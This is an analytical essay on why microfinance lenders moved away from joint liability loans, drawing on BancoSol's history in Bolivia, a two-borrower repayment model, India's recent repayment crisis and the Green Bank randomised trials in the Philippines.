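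One of BancoSol's star clients, a maker of leather goods, joined in 1993 and expanded from a single room to a four-storey house. In 1999 he left his solidarity group and became an individual borrower. The next year his sales fell from $2,500 a month to $850. He borrowed another $26,000 from Caja Los Andes, joined the debtors' movement in mid-2001, and stopped paying BancoSol that November. He was away trying to collect money from his own customers when Marconi and Mosley called to interview him.

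In the countryside, social pressure worked against the lenders. They had always asked the head of a community for permission to work there and for help collecting repayments. During the crisis, MacLean reports, some of these leaders ordered people not to pay and threatened those who wanted to. Whole communities openly refused to repay, whereas the economists who worried about collusion had mostly imagined a few neighbours agreeing on a false story.

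Marconi and Mosley's figures show how differently lenders came through these years:

| Share of portfolio in arrears (%) | Type of loan | 1997 | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BancoSol | Moving from group to individual | 1.9 | 7.0 | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| Caja Los Andes | Individual | – | 6.5 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| FIE | Individual | 2.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Pro Mujer | Group | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
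| CRECER | Group | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Consumer lenders | Individual | 19.4 | 29.6 | 29.5 | – |

### Unequal loans, competition or the crisis?

BancoSol had three plausible reasons to change, supported by different kinds of evidence. The earliest was that group members needed loans of different sizes. Clients were already complaining about loan sizes in 1995, when BancoSol's arrears were very low and the recession was years away. But the Ohio State survey covered only people who still had loans, so it cannot show why others had left. Groups had presumably been growing more unequal since PRODEM started them, and a lender without competitors could have kept ignoring the problem.

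BancoSol moved to individual loans because of competition. MacLean, who visited the main lenders, writes that market demands forced BancoSol to change its method, and that it switched gradually to avoid losing ground. *Commercialization and Crisis in Bolivian Microfinance* (2001) also links competition to the spread of individual loans, and adds that lenders with a social mission were losing their better-off clients. An employee of one consumer lender said that clients now chose the lender, instead of the other way around.

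The timing also fits this explanation. BancoSol raised its maximum loan from $30,000 to $100,000 before the middle of 1999, when its arrears were still far below their peak. It kept moving towards individual loans after most of the consumer lenders had collapsed, so it was not only copying them. Caja Los Andes was still operating and growing fast. Its portfolio rose from $28 million in 1998 to $69 million in 2003, while BancoSol's grew from $74 million to $84 million.

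The case that the crisis caused the move to individual loans is weaker than BancoSol's arrears suggest. Still, the two established individual lenders had fewer bad loans, and MacLean dates many lenders' retreat from solidarity credit to 1999. He also describes how arrears could break up a group. Some lenders, mostly rural ones, began accepting payments from individual members when the others could not pay. The group was still in arrears, so reliable members had reason to leave, and lenders began offering them individual loans.

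But BancoSol was making many more individual loans by the time its arrears peaked in 2001, and the published figures don't separate these from group loans. The leather manufacturer, for example, defaulted after he had left his group. Joint liability didn't have to fail in a recession, since the lenders with the best record, Pro Mujer and CRECER, used groups throughout. They organised women into village banks of about 25 members, with smaller solidarity groups inside them.

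Joint liability may not explain why Pro Mujer and CRECER succeeded. Almost all their clients were women, their loans averaged $134 compared with $901 at other microfinance lenders, and they offered training. Each village bank also had its own fund, from which members could vote to make emergency loans to one another. Marconi and Mosley think these services made borrowers loyal, so that a woman with several debts paid Pro Mujer or CRECER first. Because the loans were so small, one member's debt was also less likely to grow much larger than the others'.

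Competition for clients with unequal loan needs best explains why BancoSol began moving to individual loans. The crisis probably sped up the change. Because BancoSol is only one bank, its case doesn't show how far competition generally pushes lenders away from joint liability.

### What replaced the group guarantee

When BancoSol gave up the group guarantee, it needed other ways to find out about borrowers and other reasons for them to repay. It began assessing borrowers individually, much as its rivals did, and checked applicants against credit records. The banking regulator kept a register of debts, but in the 1990s only banks and other regulated lenders could use it. The charities had their own register, which listed only debts in legal collection or already written off, so a woman keeping up payments on four loans did not appear in it. When PRODEM became a regulated lender in 2000 and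 gained access to the official register, it discovered that many of its old clients were behind on debts to other lenders. Their solidarity partners either had not known or had not told PRODEM.

BancoSol also took more collateral, at least for a time. Mortgages backed 8% of its portfolio in 1999 and 34% in 2002. The increase came largely from new home loans, which grew from almost nothing to 26% of the portfolio over the same years, so it does not mean that BancoSol was asking market traders to pledge their houses. Personal guarantees backed another 59% in 2002. These may include what remained of the solidarity groups, but a personal guarantee can also come from one relative or friend, who is responsible for a single loan and doesn't have to be a borrower.

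In the longer run, the bank relied mainly on its officers' judgement. Koenigsfest told Srivats in *For Bolivian bank BancoSol, unsecured individual loan is its key differentiator* that about 90% of its individual lending was unsecured, and that only 0.8% of its loans were non-performing, even though it counted loans as non-performing after just 30 days. By law the bank had to consult two credit bureaus before lending. It made 15,000 loans a month, too many for its risk team of about 100 people to examine one by one, so the team checked whether officers were following the procedures. BancoSol had no separate collections department, so the officer who proposed a loan also had to collect it. This gave him some of the same reasons to choose borrowers carefully and monitor them that their neighbours had under joint liability.

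## How competition and profit change a lender's choice of contract

When Caja Los Andes and the consumer lenders began competing for BancoSol's clients, those clients had less to lose by defaulting because they could borrow elsewhere. De Quidt and colleagues built a theory of the decline of joint liability on this observation. They argue that commercialization, by which they mean competition and a shift from non-profit to for-profit lending, explains at least part of the decline, though their own data support only some of the argument.

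### Two borrowers and a lender

The theory extends Besley and Coate's model of repayment. In a simplified version, two borrowers each borrow 1 unit of money for a project that succeeds with probability p. The projects succeed or fail independently, and a borrower whose project fails has nothing to repay with. As before, the lender's only penalty for default is refusing to lend to the defaulter again, because the courts are too slow to help. *On the Viability of Group Lending when Microfinance Meets the Market* (Arnold, Reeder and Steger, 2013) cites a sample of microfinance lenders from 74 countries in which enforcing a contract took 645 days on average.

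To break even, the lender must recover c per loan on average to cover the money it lent and its costs. Under individual liability, it gets paid with probability p, so it must charge c/p. Under joint liability, suppose that a borrower who succeeds also pays for a partner who fails. The lender then loses money only if both fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)². It can therefore charge c/(1 − (1 − p)²), which is less than c/p.

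If p is 0.9 and c is 1.1, an individual borrower has to repay 1.1/0.9, or 1.22. A joint borrower has to repay 1.1/0.99, or 1.11. Joint liability therefore cuts the interest rate from 22% to 11%.

She gets this lower rate only because she has promised to cover her partner, and her partner fails one time in ten. When that happens, she owes 2.22. Assume her project has earned enough to pay that. Whether she wants to pay depends on how much she values future credit. Suppose staying in good standing with this lender is worth 1.8 more to her today than whatever credit she could find after a default.

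A borrower with an individual loan repays because she pays 1.22 to keep something worth 1.8. If she has a joint loan and her partner fails, she would have to pay 2.22 to keep the same thing, so she defaults on both loans unless her partner or neighbours can impose a social penalty worth at least 0.42 to her.

If borrowers cannot punish each other by that extra 0.42, the lender recovers its money only when both projects succeed, which is 81% of the time. It would then have to charge 1.36, more than for an individual loan. Repayment under joint liability is therefore 99% if borrowers can punish each other that much and 81% if they cannot, compared with 90% under individual liability. Arnold and colleagues give an example from Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, where borrowers repaid group loans much better than individual loans in good times, but worse after the drought of 1982–83, when many more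 of them presumably had partners who could not pay.

The 99% figure depends on the two projects being independent. If both women farm the same valley and always fail together, as in the drought, the lender recovers 90% under either contract. Holding the value of good standing at 1.8, by contrast, makes joint liability look less favorable than it does in the full model. There, the value is somewhat higher under joint liability because a borrower whose partner covers for her is less likely to lose her access to credit, so the penalty needed would be smaller than 0.42.

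### When a defaulter can borrow elsewhere

Suppose a second lender opens in the same market and does not know who has defaulted on the first. A woman who defaults can then get a new loan sooner, so staying in good standing with her current lender is worth less to her. In the table, the loans stay the same and only that value falls.

| Value of staying in good standing | Does she repay an individual loan of 1.22? | Penalty needed for her to cover her partner under joint liability |
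|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | Yes | None |
| 1.80 | Yes | 0.42 |
| 1.50 | Yes | 0.72 |
| 1.30 | Yes | 0.92 |
| 1.15 | No | 1.07 |

As good standing becomes less valuable to a borrower, joint liability fails before individual lending does, because it sometimes requires her to pay twice as much to keep the same access to credit. If her neighbours can impose a penalty of 0.5, a non-profit lender can offer her a joint loan when good standing is worth 1.8 but not when it is worth 1.5. It can safely offer her an individual loan whenever good standing is worth more than 1.22.

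The bottom row shows the case where competition is so fierce that nobody would repay even an individual loan. A lender could still make joint loans to people with very strong ties. De Quidt and colleagues doubt that a market would stay in that state, because many lenders would be competing for borrowers to whom none of them could profitably make an individual loan.

Some independent evidence suggests that competition weakens repayment. De Quidt and colleagues cite a study of Uganda by McIntosh, de Janvry and Sadoulet, who found that repayment to an established lender worsened as its competitors multiplied. They attributed this more to borrowers taking several loans at once than to the weaker threat of losing any one lender.

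Growing loans can undermine joint liability in the same way, even without a rival. Suppose both women borrow 2 units instead of 1, and the value of good standing doubles to 3.6. Covering a failed partner costs 4.44, so the penalty has to be at least 0.84. The actual penalty may be too small, because a neighbour's anger probably doesn't double when the loan does. BancoSol's groups had trouble because some members outgrew the others, but in this model joint liability can fail even when both women's businesses grow at the same pace.

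### What a for-profit lender would choose

So far the lender has charged just enough to break even, as a non-profit might. De Quidt and colleagues assume that a non-profit chooses the contract that is best for borrowers. In their model, this is joint liability whenever the lender can offer it without making a loss. A borrower pays 1.10 per loan on average under either contract, because that is what the lender must recover. But she loses access to credit after one loan in ten under individual liability, compared with one in a hundred under joint liability.

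In this model, a non-profit gives up joint liability when competition has made it impossible to sustain, and its borrowers are worse off afterwards. So the fact that lenders have dropped joint liability does not prove that it had failed.

A for-profit lender charges as much as borrowers will pay before they prefer to default. On an individual loan that is 1.8, and since nine borrowers in ten pay, the lender collects 1.62 per loan on average. On a joint loan, each woman must be willing to pay twice. If her neighbours could impose a penalty of 0.42 for defaulting, the most the lender can charge is half of 2.22 (1.8 plus 0.42), or 1.11, which leaves no profit. Joint lending matches the 1.62 only if the penalty is at least 1.47. Where neighbours could impose a penalty between 0.42 and 1.47, a non-profit would choose joint liability and a for-profit would choose individual liability.

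Competition moves the for-profit toward joint liability, whereas it moves the non-profit toward individual loans. If competition lowers the value of good standing from 1.8 to 1.5, the most the lender can charge for an individual loan falls by the full 0.3. The most it can charge for a joint loan falls by only 0.15, because the borrower makes two payments to keep one relationship. This reduces the advantage of individual lending, so the penalty above which the for-profit prefers joint liability falls from 1.47 to 1.23. A legal limit on interest can have a similar effect. If the government capped charges at 1.3 while good standing was still worth 1.8, the for-profit would choose joint liability at any penalty above 0.56.

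These figures again hold the value of future credit fixed, although in the full model a more expensive loan is also less worth keeping. The full model also requires borrowers to be somewhat impatient. With p at 0.9, they must value money received one loan later at less than about 91% of its value today. Otherwise, joint liability would always be more profitable and every lender would use it.

In the model in *Market Structure and Borrower Welfare in Microfinance* (De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2012), a monopolist exploits joint liability to some extent by using women's friendships as security for a higher charge. Borrowers are still at least as well off as with an individual loan from the same monopolist, because the charge must be low enough that a woman is willing to repay her partner's loan as well as her own. In simulations based on data from real lenders, borrowers' welfare rose by 12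 to 20% when a monopolist that preferred individual loans was forced to use joint liability. It rose by 54 to 73% when a non-profit replaced the monopolist, so the price of the loan mattered much more than the form of liability.

Arnold and colleagues dispute the assumption that borrowers prefer the contract with the better repayment rate. They use Besley and Coate's original model, in which a defaulter suffers a penalty that grows with her earnings. The penalty, such as harassment by the bank or the loss of her good name, benefits nobody. Under individual liability, only borrowers who have earned little default, so their penalties are small. Under joint liability, some women who have earned a fair amount also default, because they would repay their own loan but not their partner's as well, and their penalties are larger. Without strong cooperation or social sanctions, borrowers may therefore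 be better off with individual loans, and lenders competing for customers may end up offering them, even though joint loans would have a higher repayment rate and a lower interest rate.

De Quidt and colleagues' claim that joint liability is better for borrowers where it is feasible is thus a result of their model, in which borrowers who repay for each other never carry out the penalties they threaten. Real groups sometimes do, as the demolished house in Bangladesh showed. Another common explanation for the decline of joint liability is that borrowers dislike having their friendships used as security. De Quidt and colleagues reply that this can explain the decline only if that dislike has grown, and they know of no data on whether it has.

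### Testing the theory on real lenders

The evidence for a general retreat from joint liability was mostly famous cases such as Grameen and BancoSol until De Quidt and colleagues studied the MIX Market database, to which microfinance lenders around the world reported their accounts. The database included 583 lenders that had stated at least twice between 2008 and 2014 how many of their loans were individual. Within these lenders, the individual share of loans rose by roughly 5 percentage points over the period, which is a real but slow decline in group lending.

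The figure may miss part of the change. MIX counted a loan as group lending if some aspect of the decision to lend depended on the group, even if the members did not guarantee one another. A lender that dropped the guarantee but kept its groups, as Grameen did, might have reported no change. Reporting was also incomplete, and the 548 lenders in the main statistical tests held only about 30% of the total loan value in the database.

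The study had no direct measure of competition between microlenders, so it combined each country's density of bank branches, density of cash machines and domestic credit relative to national income. It then compared lenders within the same region or country, and the same lenders over time.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| For-profits use joint liability less than non-profits | Held. Non-profits' individual share was about 10 to 20 points lower |
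| For-profits use joint liability more as competition grows | Held. A one-standard-deviation rise in the competition measure went with a fall of 6 to 8 points in their individual share |
| Non-profits use joint liability less as competition grows | Not clearly. The estimated change was close to zero |

The for-profit result is the most impressive, because few people would have predicted it without the theory and it runs against the general trend. It held after adjustment for national income, the spread of mobile phones, loan size and lenders' costs. The non-profit prediction was meant to explain the well-known cases. Non-profit lenders were expected to retreat from joint liability when they faced new rivals, but on average they didn't. The measure of competition may be at fault, because the number of cash machines in a country can grow without any new microlenders opening in its villages.

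The growth of for-profit lending can't explain much of the 5-point rise, because the rise happened within individual lenders, and few of them seem to have changed from non-profit to for-profit. Competition can't explain much of it either, if it had no effect on non-profits' choice of contract and pushed for-profits towards joint liability.

Newer lenders were more often for-profits, which make more individual loans, but this shift could have raised the average lender's share of individual loans only slightly. The for-profit share of lenders rose by well under 10 percentage points in the decade to 2009. Even a 10-point rise would add only 2 points to the average, given a 20-point difference between for-profits and other lenders in the share of loans made to individuals. The effect on borrowers would be larger if the new for-profits grew faster than other lenders, but the data cannot show whether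 they did.

### Lenders that learn to do without groups

A competing explanation, that lenders move away from group lending as they gain experience, better fits how individual lenders change over time. Ahlin and Suandi (2019) reached this conclusion in *A Matter of Experience?*, using the same MIX data. A new lender doesn't know its clients, so it relies on their neighbours to choose and watch them. After ten or fifteen years, it has repayment records and loan officers who know the market, so it can judge borrowers itself.

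The effect of a lender's age is hard to separate from a general trend, because every lender gets a year older every year. If all of them make more individual loans in 2014 than in 2008, the cause could be their age or some other change. Ahlin and Suandi dealt with this partly by sorting lenders into five age bands and assuming that age matters only when a lender moves from one band to the next. Two lenders in the same year can then differ because one has just changed bands. The result depends on that assumption. De Quidt and colleagues' tests remove any change common to all lenders in a given year, so they provide little evidence for or against an effect of ageing. De Quidt and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary.

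BancoSol's history is compatible with both explanations. By the time most of its lending was individual, it was a decade older and had several new rivals. Caja Los Andes is harder to explain by age, since it assessed borrowers individually from the start, using a method it got from consultants. Lenders can evidently buy some of the experience that others take years to gain.

Ahlin and Suandi also found that lenders use groups more in poorer and slower-growing economies. If they are right, joint liability need not disappear as the industry matures. New lenders in poor places would keep starting with it and drop it once they no longer needed it. But commercialization makes joint liability harder to sustain, since new competitors can undermine it even among borrowers whom it still serves well.

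### How common joint liability is now

No reliable worldwide count of joint liability loans exists, and the older estimates disagree. De Quidt and colleagues reported in 2012 that solidarity groups received 54% of the loans made by 715 lenders in 2009, but only 18% of the money, because group loans are small. In their later sample, around 70% of loans were individual. The two samples cover different lenders, so comparing them does not measure change over time.

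Some lenders still use joint liability. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, by Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, followed borrowers with joint liability contracts in Sierra Leone for five years. In India, microfinance loans are still normally described as joint liability loans. A newsletter from the brokerage Zerodha says that Indian microfinance works mainly through joint liability groups, typically of five to ten women.

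Sa-Dhan, an association of Indian microlenders, reported that the sector had 82.8 million clients and 3.81 trillion rupees of outstanding loans in March 2025. It calls this lending the "JLG model", short for joint liability group. In addition, 8.5 million self-help groups owed banks 3.04 trillion rupees. Members of these groups save together and usually borrow jointly from a bank, and most of the groups belong to a separate tradition backed by the government.

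It is unknown how many of the 82.8 million would have to pay for a neighbour, because the credit records behind TransUnion CIBIL and Sa-Dhan's *Microfinance Outlook September 2025* (2025) combine loans to individuals, to joint liability groups and to individuals within such groups. A woman may also belong to a joint liability group on paper while her lender collects only her own debt, much as at the Philippine bank where loan officers decided whether to enforce the rule. Totals for the Indian industry therefore give only an upper limit on the use of joint liability.

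### India's repayment crisis

Microfinance repayment in India worsened in the year to March 2025. The share of loans at least 90 days late rose from 2.04% to 4.83% among the lenders Sa-Dhan tracks, and the sector's outstanding loans shrank by 14%. The head of IDFC First Bank said the bank normally lost about 1.6% on its joint liability loans, which were concentrated in flood-hit Tamil Nadu, and now expected to lose about 5%. Banks cut back more than other lenders, and their new lending to joint liability groups fell by 58% that year, according to central bank figures reported in *Bank lending to small borrowers slows down* (Petkar, 2025).

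Sa-Dhan mainly blamed overborrowing, with many clients taking loans from several lenders at once. The Microfinance Industry Network (MFIN), to which many of those lenders belong, thought this was exaggerated. MFIN's *Micro Matters* (2025) attributes the trouble to a heatwave, outsiders who incited borrowers in several states, stories about excessive debt and the Karnataka government's measures on small loans. It says that only 5.8% of clients had more than three lenders at the start of the year. *Micro Finance Institutions* (2025), an update from the credit rating agency ICRA, puts the share at 25% in September 2024, though it counts only the customers of specialist microfinance companies. Those customers matter most here, so MFIN's figure is not very reassuring.

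A woman with four lenders resembles the model's borrower, who can default on one lender and still find credit. But she also has to repay four debts from one income, and would struggle to do so even if she wanted to keep all four lenders. India's figures can't distinguish this weaker incentive to repay from the strain of too much debt. They also don't compare joint loans with individual ones, so they don't show that joint liability made the crisis worse.

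The industry responded with limits it calls guardrails, which it introduced from July 2024 and tightened in April 2025. According to NDTV's *3-Lender Rule, Rs 2 Lakh Cap*, a borrower may now have no more than three microfinance lenders and 200,000 rupees of debt. Lenders also report loans to credit bureaus daily. If these measures work, a defaulter has fewer other lenders to turn to, so good standing is worth more and joint liability should become easier to sustain.

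Such limits can also weaken the reason to repay. A borrower gains little by repaying her current loan if she expects the lender to refuse her the next one anyway. ICRA warned in August 2025 that late payments would probably stay high for some months, because lenders were rejecting more applicants and leaving borrowers with less cash.

By 2026, a much smaller share of microfinance lending was overdue. IANS's *Higher‑ticket loans account for 41 pc of microfinance disbursements as delinquency falls* (2026) cites a report that the share more than 30 days overdue fell from 6.08% to 1.89% in the year to June. *MicroLend* (2026), from the credit bureau CRIF High Mark, shows a similar fall in the share up to 90 days late, from 4.1% in March 2025 to 1.4% a year later. It also reports that about 95% of outstanding lending was to people with no more than three lenders.

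The figures improved partly because lenders got rid of bad loans and bad customers. ICRA had already attributed an early fall in overdue loans to lenders writing loans off and selling them to companies that specialise in collecting them. Gupta (2026), in *India's 10 Million Microfinance Exits Test the Credit Boom*, added up central bank figures for April to September 2025 and January to March 2026 and found that the number of microfinance borrowers fell by more than 10 million over those nine months. No official data show whether these people borrowed elsewhere or stopped borrowing. Lending grew in early 2026 after seven quarters of decline, but SIDBI, India's development bank for small firms, recorded another 3% fall between March and June.

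### Is India moving to individual loans?

Speakers at an Indian industry conference saw a growing shift towards individual credit, according to the Bharat Fintech Summit's *From Groups to Individuals*. DSIJ's *India's Financial Inclusion Engine Is All Set for a Structural Change* goes further and argues that group liability no longer drives repayment. Neither is strong evidence, since a conference about new lending technology is likely to attract people who want to sell it, and the DSIJ article is an opinion piece in an investment magazine.

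The lending figures also point in this direction, but they are not conclusive. In IANS's report, loans above 75,000 rupees made up 41% of new microfinance lending, and the share of loans below 50,000 rupees continued to shrink. Amar Ujala's *माइक्रोफाइनेंस के कर्जदारों का बदल रहा रुख* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article on credit bureau data, reports that the average loan in July to September 2026 was 63,100 rupees, up 17.5%. Many of the small finance banks that lend alongside the microfinance companies are also moving toward secured loans. In *Small Finance Banks* (2025), ICRA expected these loans to drive the banks' growth after losses in microfinance.

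In the two-borrower model, larger loans make joint liability harder to sustain, so lenders may be dropping it as they move to wealthier clients. But they can also make larger loans to women who still belong to groups, and no published figures show how many lenders have done each. A lender that now checks every applicant's debts at a credit bureau also needs her neighbours' knowledge less, as Ahlin and Suandi's explanation would suggest.

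If India does abandon joint liability, lenders will probably cite the losses of 2024–25 as the reason. But over the same year, while late payments on microfinance loans more than doubled, the share of loans to India's self-help groups in default fell to 1.74%. These groups are not a fair test of joint liability, because they have their own savings and the support of a large government programme. Still, many of their members are poor women who borrow together, so their repayment record complicates the lenders' case.

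## The Philippine experiments that removed joint liability

The histories of Grameen and BancoSol don't isolate the effect of joint liability, because too much else was changing at the time. The Green Bank of Caraga, a for-profit rural bank in the Philippines, made a cleaner comparison. From August 2004 it removed joint liability from randomly chosen lending centres on the island of Leyte and kept it in the others. A year later it began a second trial in communities where it had never lent before. Giné and Karlan, who ran both trials with the bank, found no clear rise in default in either.

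The one-year results came out in 2006, followed by further working papers in 2008 and 2009 and a final journal article in 2014. Some figures changed between versions, and a few of those changes affect how strong the trials' evidence is.

### Removing the guarantee on Leyte

Green Bank's programme followed Grameen's model, with groups of five inside centres that began with fifteen to thirty women from one community. A first loan was 1,000 to 5,000 pesos, roughly $18 to $90, repayable over 8 to 25 weeks with interest of 2.5% a month on the original sum. Most borrowers had small trading, tailoring, food or farming businesses, according to *Group versus Individual Liability for Microfinance Borrowers in the Philippines*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which did the fieldwork. If a woman missed a payment, the other four in her group owed the money, and if they could not pay, the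 whole centre owed it. Besides relying on neighbours to screen borrowers, the bank sent officers to visit each business and check whether the cash flow the owner reported could cover her payments.

The sample included all 169 centres on the island, which 11 credit officers ran between them. Giné and Karlan report in their 2006 paper that the officers did not want responsibility for more than one converted centre each until they had seen its members repay. The bank therefore converted 11 centres in August 2004, one per officer, then 24 more that November and 45 in May 2005. Every officer ended up with both converted and unconverted centres. The repayment records run to May 2007, long enough for a woman who borrowed continuously to take nine loans.

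In a converted centre, staff told members that they no longer had to pay for one another or sign for one another's loans. No group objected, and the researchers often saw members clap. The weekly meetings, the interest rate and the prospect of another loan did not change. Members still had to save the same total amount, but the part that had gone into group and centre funds now went into each woman's own account. The conversion therefore removed the common fund as well as joint liability. The other centres kept their common funds until January 2006, when the bank ended compulsory group savings everywhere.

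The Leyte trial could separate the effect of monitoring and pressing borrowers from the effect of selecting them. If a lender offers joint loans in one village and individual loans in another, and the joint loans perform better, neighbours may have kept bad risks out of the groups, or they may have admitted ordinary borrowers and then pressed them to repay. On Leyte, the existing clients had all joined and chosen their partners before they knew of any change. Neighbours had screened the women in both kinds of centre in the same way, so if the converted women defaulted more, the reason would be weaker monitoring and enforcement. For the same reason, comparing these women could not show whether Ghatak's screening effect exists.

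### What happened to default

The table gives the main estimates from the 2014 article, with effects in percentage points. The intervals follow from its standard errors.

| Borrowers on Leyte | Measure of default | Average | Effect of individual liability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing clients | Share of the loan overdue at its end | 0.2% | −0.1 | −0.3 to +0.1 |
| Existing clients | Any amount overdue at its end | 4.5% | +0.8 | −1.6 to +3.2 |
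| Existing clients | Any amount overdue 30 days later | 3.1% | +1.1 | −1.1 to +3.3 |
| New clients | Any amount overdue 30 days later | 12.9% | +2.5 | −1.0 to +6.0 |

The evidence is stronger on the bank's losses than on how many borrowers fell behind. If the bank had $100,000 of loans coming due, the interval makes it unlikely that conversion left more than about $100 extra unpaid at the end of the term. But the results don't rule out an increase of 3.3 percentage points in the proportion of existing clients' loans with something still overdue after a month, which would more than double it. Because the overdue sums were small, such an increase would add little to the bank's losses. Giné and Karlan conclude that they can rule out most economically important effects, which is fair for the bank's losses but too strong for a borrower's chance of falling behind.

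Giné and Karlan also report the 30-day estimate inconsistently. Their text gives a fall of 1.1 points, plus or minus 2.2, but their table shows a rise of the same size. The 2009 working paper reports a fall of 1.058 points, with a wider margin of 3.218. For the share of money overdue, it reports a fall of 0.034 points, plus or minus 0.047, which is more precise than the final figure. *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement* (Giné and Karlan 2008) puts the average for the 30-day measure at 0.2%, not 3.1%, for essentially the same loans, so the two versions must count overdue loans differently. None of the versions finds a statistically significant rise.

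Missed weekly payments barely changed either. Existing clients failed to pay in full in 7.5% of weeks, and conversion raised that by an estimated half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

Loans became smaller after conversion, which may have made them easier to repay and so hidden some harm from removing joint liability. Giné and Karlan therefore separately examined 2,985 loans issued before a conversion date and due after it. The women had taken these loans expecting their neighbours to share liability, which the bank removed partway through the term. Default at the end of the term rose by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points from an average of 1%. This eases the concern about loan size, but almost none of these loans had anything overdue 30 days later, so there was very little default for joint liability to prevent.

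### Less monitoring, but not more default

In November 2005, surveyors asked members what they knew about one another. When existing clients estimated how many payments another member had missed in the past three months, they were off by about 0.67 payments on average. Conversion increased that error by 0.09 for existing clients and by 0.26 for new ones. New clients also became about 6 points less accurate at predicting who would miss a payment in the next three months.

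Members were as likely as before to know what business another woman ran and how much she owed each week. They were also as good at saying whether she had missed any payments, which about three-quarters of them got right. Giné and Karlan summarise these results as a reduced ability to report who had missed payments, but their figures show a decline only in knowing how many payments were missed. A woman who has to contribute each time her neighbour falls short has a reason to remember the number. As Giné and Karlan acknowledge, some of the apparent decline in monitoring may therefore reflect members forgetting missed payments they no longer had to help cover.

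Still, converted centres seemed to police their members less. Their penalties for lateness, absence and missed payments were about a fifth lower. Fewer of the women who had recently left had been forced out, and those who had were more likely to have been pushed out by the credit officer and less likely by their neighbours. Christmas parties were just as common but cheaper, perhaps because members had grown less close or because the centres no longer had a fund to pay for them.

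Members in converted centres also lent to one another less than they otherwise might have. Between November 2004 and January 2006, lending ties as a share of all possible ties between members rose by about 5 percentage points in joint liability centres but hardly grew in converted ones. Giné and Karlan describe these loans as side-loans to help with a payment, though the survey question covered any loan outside the bank's programme. Lending was the only one of seven kinds of social tie that changed, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

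Joint liability did some of what economists expected, giving members a reason to keep track of one another and probably to help one another. But when the bank removed it, average default did not measurably rise. Screening alone can't explain this. It might explain why existing clients kept repaying, since their neighbours had picked them under the old rule, but clients who joined after the conversion had not been screened in the same way and showed no clear increase in default either. These newer clients did, however, join centres whose habits had formed under joint liability. More likely, most women already had enough other reasons to repay, including the prospect of another loan and being seen by everyone at the meeting.

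### Borrowers with weaker ties

Joint liability may have mattered for one group, though this is not visible in the average. At centre meetings in late 2004, a surveyor asked each woman in turn to stand, and asked the others to raise a hand if they were related to her, had known her since childhood, bought from her or visited her every week. The surveyor also asked about trust, such as whether they had lent her money or went to her for advice.

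Women with fewer everyday connections defaulted more after conversion than similar women who stayed under joint liability. If nobody at the centre knew a woman in any of these ways, the overdue share of her loan rose by an estimated 0.86, apparently in percentage points, which is several times the average. The estimated effect shrank as more members knew her and reached zero when about 70% did. The measures of trust showed no such pattern.

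Giné and Karlan offer two explanations. One is that a well-connected woman has more to lose if her neighbours see her default, even when none of them has to pay for her. The other is that trustworthy people may have more connections and repay under any contract. The first explanation fits Besley and Coate's idea of social collateral, and it implies that a lender with many near-strangers in its centres should be more careful about dropping joint liability.

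But the result is fragile because it came from comparing several measures of social ties, and a different measure stood out in the one-year results. Those showed a significant pattern for trust and no clear pattern for everyday connections. The early version also counted the ties that a woman reported herself, while the final version counted those that others reported to her. I would not base a lending rule on this result, but it is a good reason not to assume that an average effect of zero means no effect on anyone.

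### Larger centres, smaller loans

Conversion increased the number of active borrowers in a centre by 2.8, compared with an average of about 15, and the number of new clients every three months by 0.84, compared with an average of 2.5. The bank did not lend significantly more in total, because the average loan shrank. Existing clients borrowed 925 pesos less, from an average of 6,844, and new clients borrowed 818 pesos less, from an average of 5,284. Existing clients' voluntary savings also fell by 310 pesos, from an average of 842.

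Giné and Karlan's explanation for why loans shrank changed between versions of their paper. In the 2006 version, they wrote that officers had become stricter about loan sizes to protect repayment, and that officers confirmed this in interviews. In the later versions, officers denied it and said that women now saw savings build up faster in their own accounts and withdrew them, which reduced how much they could borrow next time. Clients in converted centres were no more likely to complain that an officer had refused them a larger loan, which gives the later explanation some support. The difference matters because, if officers did ration credit, some of the bank's good repayment record came from their caution.

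Converted centres were also 13.7 percentage points less likely to close. By May 2007, 37 of the 87 joint liability centres had closed, compared with 26 of the 82 converted centres. J-PAL's *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports the 13.7-point difference as a 37% reduction. This was the largest effect in the trial, but the estimate is uncertain. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 29 points to an increase of nearly 2. The comparison may also slightly overstate the benefit of individual liability, because a centre that closed before the last wave of conversions presumably could not be chosen for it and would count as a joint liability closure.

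According to the 2008 draft, existing clients were about 12% more likely to stop borrowing in any period after conversion, and those with larger loans were 25% more likely, whereas new clients were 14% less likely. The 2009 paper reports the same pattern in words, but the final article omits the separate analysis of departures. The departures among larger borrowers are surprising, since BancoSol's experience suggests that they should have welcomed individual loans. Perhaps they disliked the smaller loans more than they had disliked the guarantee.

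Some women seem to have missed joint liability. In communities where a charity offered group loans with joint liability, existing clients of converted centres were 6 percentage points more likely to have such a loan, compared with an average of 11%. Giné and Karlan suggest that these women valued the insurance of having neighbours who were obliged to help.

### Did safer borrowers join?

Without joint liability, a centre might admit risky borrowers whom members would once have turned away, or reliable women who had stayed out because they did not want to cover other members' debts.

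In the survey, women reported how often in the past three months they had found it difficult to make a payment, whether or not they eventually made it. Their answers can reveal difficulties that don't appear in the bank's records because neighbours covered the payment. Existing clients gave similar answers in both kinds of centre. New clients in converted centres reported fewer difficulties than those in joint liability centres, and Giné and Karlan infer that low-risk borrowers had been avoiding joint liability. They found no sign that high-risk borrowers had joined as well.

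This runs against Ghatak's prediction that joint liability brings safe borrowers into the market. But in his model, safe borrowers can form groups with one another. A newcomer to an established Leyte centre could agree with others on a group of five, but was also liable, as a last resort, for all the centre's other members.

The evidence that new clients in converted centres were safer borrowers is weak. The 2008 draft gives an 11% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance, or 7.6% after a correction. These clients also had smaller loans and no duty to cover anyone else, both of which could make payments easier even for a woman who was no safer than the rest. The bank's own records did not show them defaulting less.

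### Starting without joint liability

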